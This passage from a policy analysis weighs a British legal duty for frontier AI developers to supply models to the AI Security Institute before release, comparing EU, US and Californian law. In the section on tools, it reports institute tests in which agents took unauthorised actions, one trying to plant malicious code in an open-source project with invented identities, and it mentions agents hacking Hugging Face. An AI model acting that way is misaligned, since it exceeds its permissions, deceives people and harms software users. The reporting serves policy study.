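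A duty to prevent harm would be much broader than a duty to share a model. It would cover all of a developer's conduct, and courts or a regulator would have to decide what counted as adequate prevention. Compliance with an access duty is easier to judge, because it depends on whether the institute received the right version in time. Ministers could therefore reject much of the committee's programme as too ambitious and still have no good reason to reject an access duty.

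The MPs acknowledged that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach", which is the best argument against the report's approach. Alongside the report, they opened a call for evidence on a global convention, which they hope Britain can secure during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

### The government's position

For most of 2026, ministers avoided committing to legislation or ruling it out. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs in July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, and pointed out that the institute already received the main models.

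The summer's accidents did not change that. In a written statement on 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) announced money for research on biological risks and for responding to incidents, and possible changes to cyber security guidance, but no duty to submit models for testing. He wrote of the risks that "no country can address them alone". On 23 September, the day before Politico revealed the White House's request to withhold models, Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

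By 12 October he was using stronger language. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), and told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not control. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament the same day, Narayan (2026) wrote that Britain could not rely solely on companies to assess their own products. However, he still relied on diplomacy to get the institute its models, crediting work with the labs and the US government for retaining early access. He said the institute was now evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

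The government then proposed a legal power of its own, tabling an amendment on 19 October to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the digital defences of essential services such as hospitals and energy companies. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described the aim modestly, as helping the government understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats. Detailed regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

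Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gave a much more alarming account of the clause. She wrote that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refused. Her main complaint was that ministers had introduced the power at the last substantive stage for amendments, when Parliament had little time to examine it.

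Even on Smith's reading, the clause would be an indirect way to get pre-deployment access. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. This route works for a model already in use, but it is much less clear that it would cover a new model that no British hospital or power company has received, which is the kind the institute wants to test.

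Andy Burnham, the prime minister, seemed to leave more room for a law. When Byrne questioned him on 30 November, he called that day the start of "a new conversation about AI" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He had just received a letter from the institute warning that companies were using AI to build their next models. He plans to seek international agreement through the G20 on technical standards, transparency and independent verification, in what the government calls the Manchester Compact. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that he wanted to remain free to introduce protections at home before those talks finish.

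Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, was far more definite on 6 December, when he told the BBC that the difficulty with a legal step would be if Britain "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also thought a legal duty to have models independently tested before release would be counter-productive, and that he said no country could pass such a law by itself. He considered having rules with nobody to regulate as bad as having all the players and no rules. The Guardian reported that officials similarly feared a new regulator might cause the institute to lose its early access to American models.

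The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had called for independent testing before release to become normal practice, including for open-weight models. She compared it with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. Reynolds and Metreweli could both be right, since a practice can become normal without a British law. But regulators can keep an unapproved aircraft or medicine off the market, so her comparison suggests something more binding than the present arrangement.

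The government normally has two months to answer a select committee's report, so Reynolds spoke well before a formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* was due. His interview is the clearest statement of the government's view so far, though Burnham could still overrule him.

### What the EU and the United States can demand

The EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission the legal power to evaluate general-purpose AI models. Britain has no equivalent. The Commission can use this power when documents alone do not settle whether a developer is complying with the law, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can demand access through the developer's API or other technical means, including access to the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million,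 whichever is higher.

Developers' duties under the Act started on 2 August 2025 and include testing the most capable models for serious risks. The Commission's powers to evaluate models and impose these fines started on 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The 2026 amendment that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems did not change these dates.

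The Commission probably cannot use this power before a launch, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Developers must tell the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for the strictest rules, or of knowing that it will. Officials may therefore learn about a model early, but this notice does not in itself allow them to test it. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act asks developers to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with some exceptions, but lets developers choose the evaluators.

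The United States has no general federal requirement that developers submit models for testing. CAISI relies on agreements with developers, and President Trump's executive order only asks them for early access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, observed that the order strengthens the state's claim to see a model before anyone else. Companies are formally free to decline, though the export controls of June 2026 gave them good reason to cooperate.

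California's law on frontier models took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, as other state laws do, but it does not require them to provide access to a model. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

| Government | What it can require | Before release? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Access to a general-purpose model, including source code | Doubtful | 2 August 2026 |
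| United States | Nothing by general law; asks for up to 30 days' access | Yes, if the developer agrees | Agreements since 2024 |
| California | A published summary of outside evaluators' involvement | By launch, but no access to the model | 1 January 2026 |
| Britain | Nothing | Yes, if the developer agrees | Voluntary since 2023 |

A British duty to supply a model before release would therefore go further than any of these laws, which supports Reynolds's view that Britain would be acting alone. Copying the EU would not solve the institute's problem, because the EU's power is strongest once a model is on sale.

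### What a British duty would have to define

The drafters would first have to decide which models to cover. The EU presumes that a model belongs in its strictest category if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's threshold is ten times higher. A threshold like this lets companies know in advance whether a model is covered, but computing power is only a rough guide to risk. A sensible law would set a threshold and let ministers change it, or add a particular model, without a new Act.

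The law would also need to specify which version of a model the developer must supply. Otherwise a company could comply by supplying an early checkpoint, then launch a much stronger model. When the institute tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, the newer one completed the institute's main simulated attack twice as often. The developer should have to supply the version it intends to release, plus a helpful-only version, and report any later change that makes the model significantly more capable. Requiring the exact final version weeks ahead would be impractical, since developers keep adjusting their safeguards until launch.

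A model can also become more dangerous when it is connected to tools. eWEEK asked whether a duty would cover only the base model or also an agent with network access, passwords and permission to act. In 122 test runs of agents between 25 and 28 July 2026, the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by agents using Mythos 5 and two by agents using GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to persuade the person who had to approve it. The institute had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' hacking filters, so the test conditions differed from those an ordinary customer would have.

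If the duty covered only the model without its tools, testing could miss this behaviour. The developer should therefore also supply the tools it plans to launch with the model, and the institute should be free to add others. The institute cannot test every combination of model and tools that customers will build, and the law should not be written as if it could.

The notice period is probably the easiest part to settle. The 30 days in the American order would allow roughly enough time for the institute's full set of tests, and would be a reasonable maximum for a major new model. Minor updates could have a much shorter period, and urgent security fixes should have none. The drafters would also have to decide whether companies must give notice before public release or before heavy internal use. Requiring it before internal use would cover risks such as the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging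 Face during a test, but it would also cover research done entirely abroad, where a British law would be hardest to enforce.

Confidentiality rules have to bind the institute as well as protect the public. A legal duty would oblige developers to give unreleased models to an organisation whose own test agents had recently reached real systems. Narayan told MPs that the institute had stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results, and was tightening internet access and monitoring. A law could set minimum security standards and limit who may see the model. It should also require the institute to publish the date it received each model, once that model is on sale, because the lack of a public list of these dates has caused much of the dispute about access since 2024.

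Penalties need to outweigh the value of an early launch, even if the offence gets no press coverage. Fines set as a percentage of worldwide turnover, as in the EU, scale with the size of the company. But even a huge fine may be impossible to collect from a developer with no office, staff or customers in Britain. This is a particular problem with open-weight models from China, because British users can download them without the developer selling anything in the country.

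A company might also avoid the duty by not launching its model in Britain. If the law applied only to models sold there, Anthropic could have released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations without having to give the institute access. Extending the duty to every model from a company that does business in Britain would close that gap. There is a case for doing so, since a criminal abroad can use a model against a British hospital whether or not it is sold in Britain. But this version of the law would also be the most likely to drive a company out of Britain, because the company could do no business there unless it shared even the models it never meant to sell there.

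Finally, an American developer might face a British order to share a model and an American order not to, a conflict no British Act can settle. The practical answer is to exempt developers whose own government legally prohibits sharing, provided that they tell the institute at once and ministers inform Parliament when it is safe to do so. The exemption should not cover informal requests. Under such a law, Anthropic and OpenAI could have answered the White House's request in September by saying that British law required them to share any model they were selling in Britain. To prevent sharing, the White House would then have had to issue a formal order, which is harder to do quietly.

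### Whether a law would cost Britain its access

Reynolds is right that Britain is in a weak bargaining position. Ritchie and colleagues, who favour regulation, wrote that the country lacks America's direct influence over the industry and the EU's power to shape markets. Britain also needs the newest models for its own cyber defence. By October 2026, the government's pilot schemes had used AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in public-sector software.

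There is some evidence that companies already hold products back. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blamed regulatory friction.

These figures support Reynolds's case less than they seem to. Britain had no frontier AI law, yet 7% of releases were delayed there, so companies sometimes launch late even without such a law. The EU has an AI Act and strict rules on data and digital markets, but its rate was only four percentage points higher, and about nine in ten releases arrived there without a delay. A percentage could hide a serious loss, since missing one exceptional hacking model may matter more than missing ten minor updates. But the figures suggest that companies tolerate a good deal of regulation to stay in a large market.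 They might tolerate less in Britain, where the market is smaller.

Europe's experience with Anthropic's hacking models is better evidence for the government's position. The institute tested Mythos 5 before its June launch without any legal power to require access, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to wait until September. Britain's relationships and expertise apparently secured earlier access than the EU's legislation did. The comparison is imperfect, because ENISA does not enforce the AI Act and the Commission's own powers began only in August. Still, it suggests that a law alone may not produce early access.

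In Constantin's account, Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Byrne is right about that too. Countries regularly set conditions for foreign products, and companies must meet them to sell there. Reynolds's claim that no single country could pass a testing law is wrong about what Parliament can do. It is also hard to reconcile with his own government's October amendment, which by Smith's account would apply to developers anywhere in the world. Reynolds's stronger point is that Parliament cannot make a company sell in Britain.

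A developer would leave Britain only if complying with the law cost it more than its British customers were worth. Supplying a model for tests that run alongside the developer's own final checks costs little, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all done it voluntarily, so they are unlikely to leave because the law required it. A power to block launches, or a duty that delayed every release by a month, would give developers a much stronger reason to leave, and Reynolds's warning deserves more weight in those cases.

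The officials' fear that a law would make companies less cooperative with the institute is a more serious objection to a narrow law. Much of the value of the institute's access comes from help beyond the model itself, such as lists of known weaknesses and regular calls with engineers. A statute could not easily compel this help, and a company that resented the law might hand over the model as required but stop volunteering the rest. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have said that they benefit from this cooperation, and a legal minimum would not prevent them from offering more.

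Ritchie pointed out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the government's argument is weakened by the institute's lack of powers of its own. Britain lost access to Mythos 5.1 under the voluntary system, when it had no frontier law for anyone to object to. Reynolds compares a law that might cause Britain to lose access with a voluntary system he treats as secure, though his colleague Narayan has told MPs that it is not.

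There is therefore a stronger case for a narrow duty than Reynolds allows, though the committee's long list of gaps does not justify as broad a duty as it implies. Parliament could require developers that sell frontier models in Britain to supply them to the institute before their British launch, or to report the foreign legal order that prevents this. This would most affect companies such as Meta and xAI, for which there is no public evidence of early access. It would do little to secure access to a model that an American company keeps in the United States, and nothing for one that the US government has formally forbidden it to share. For those models, Britain would still need an agreement with the US government, and the terms of the only one it is known to have reached, in October 2026, have not been published.
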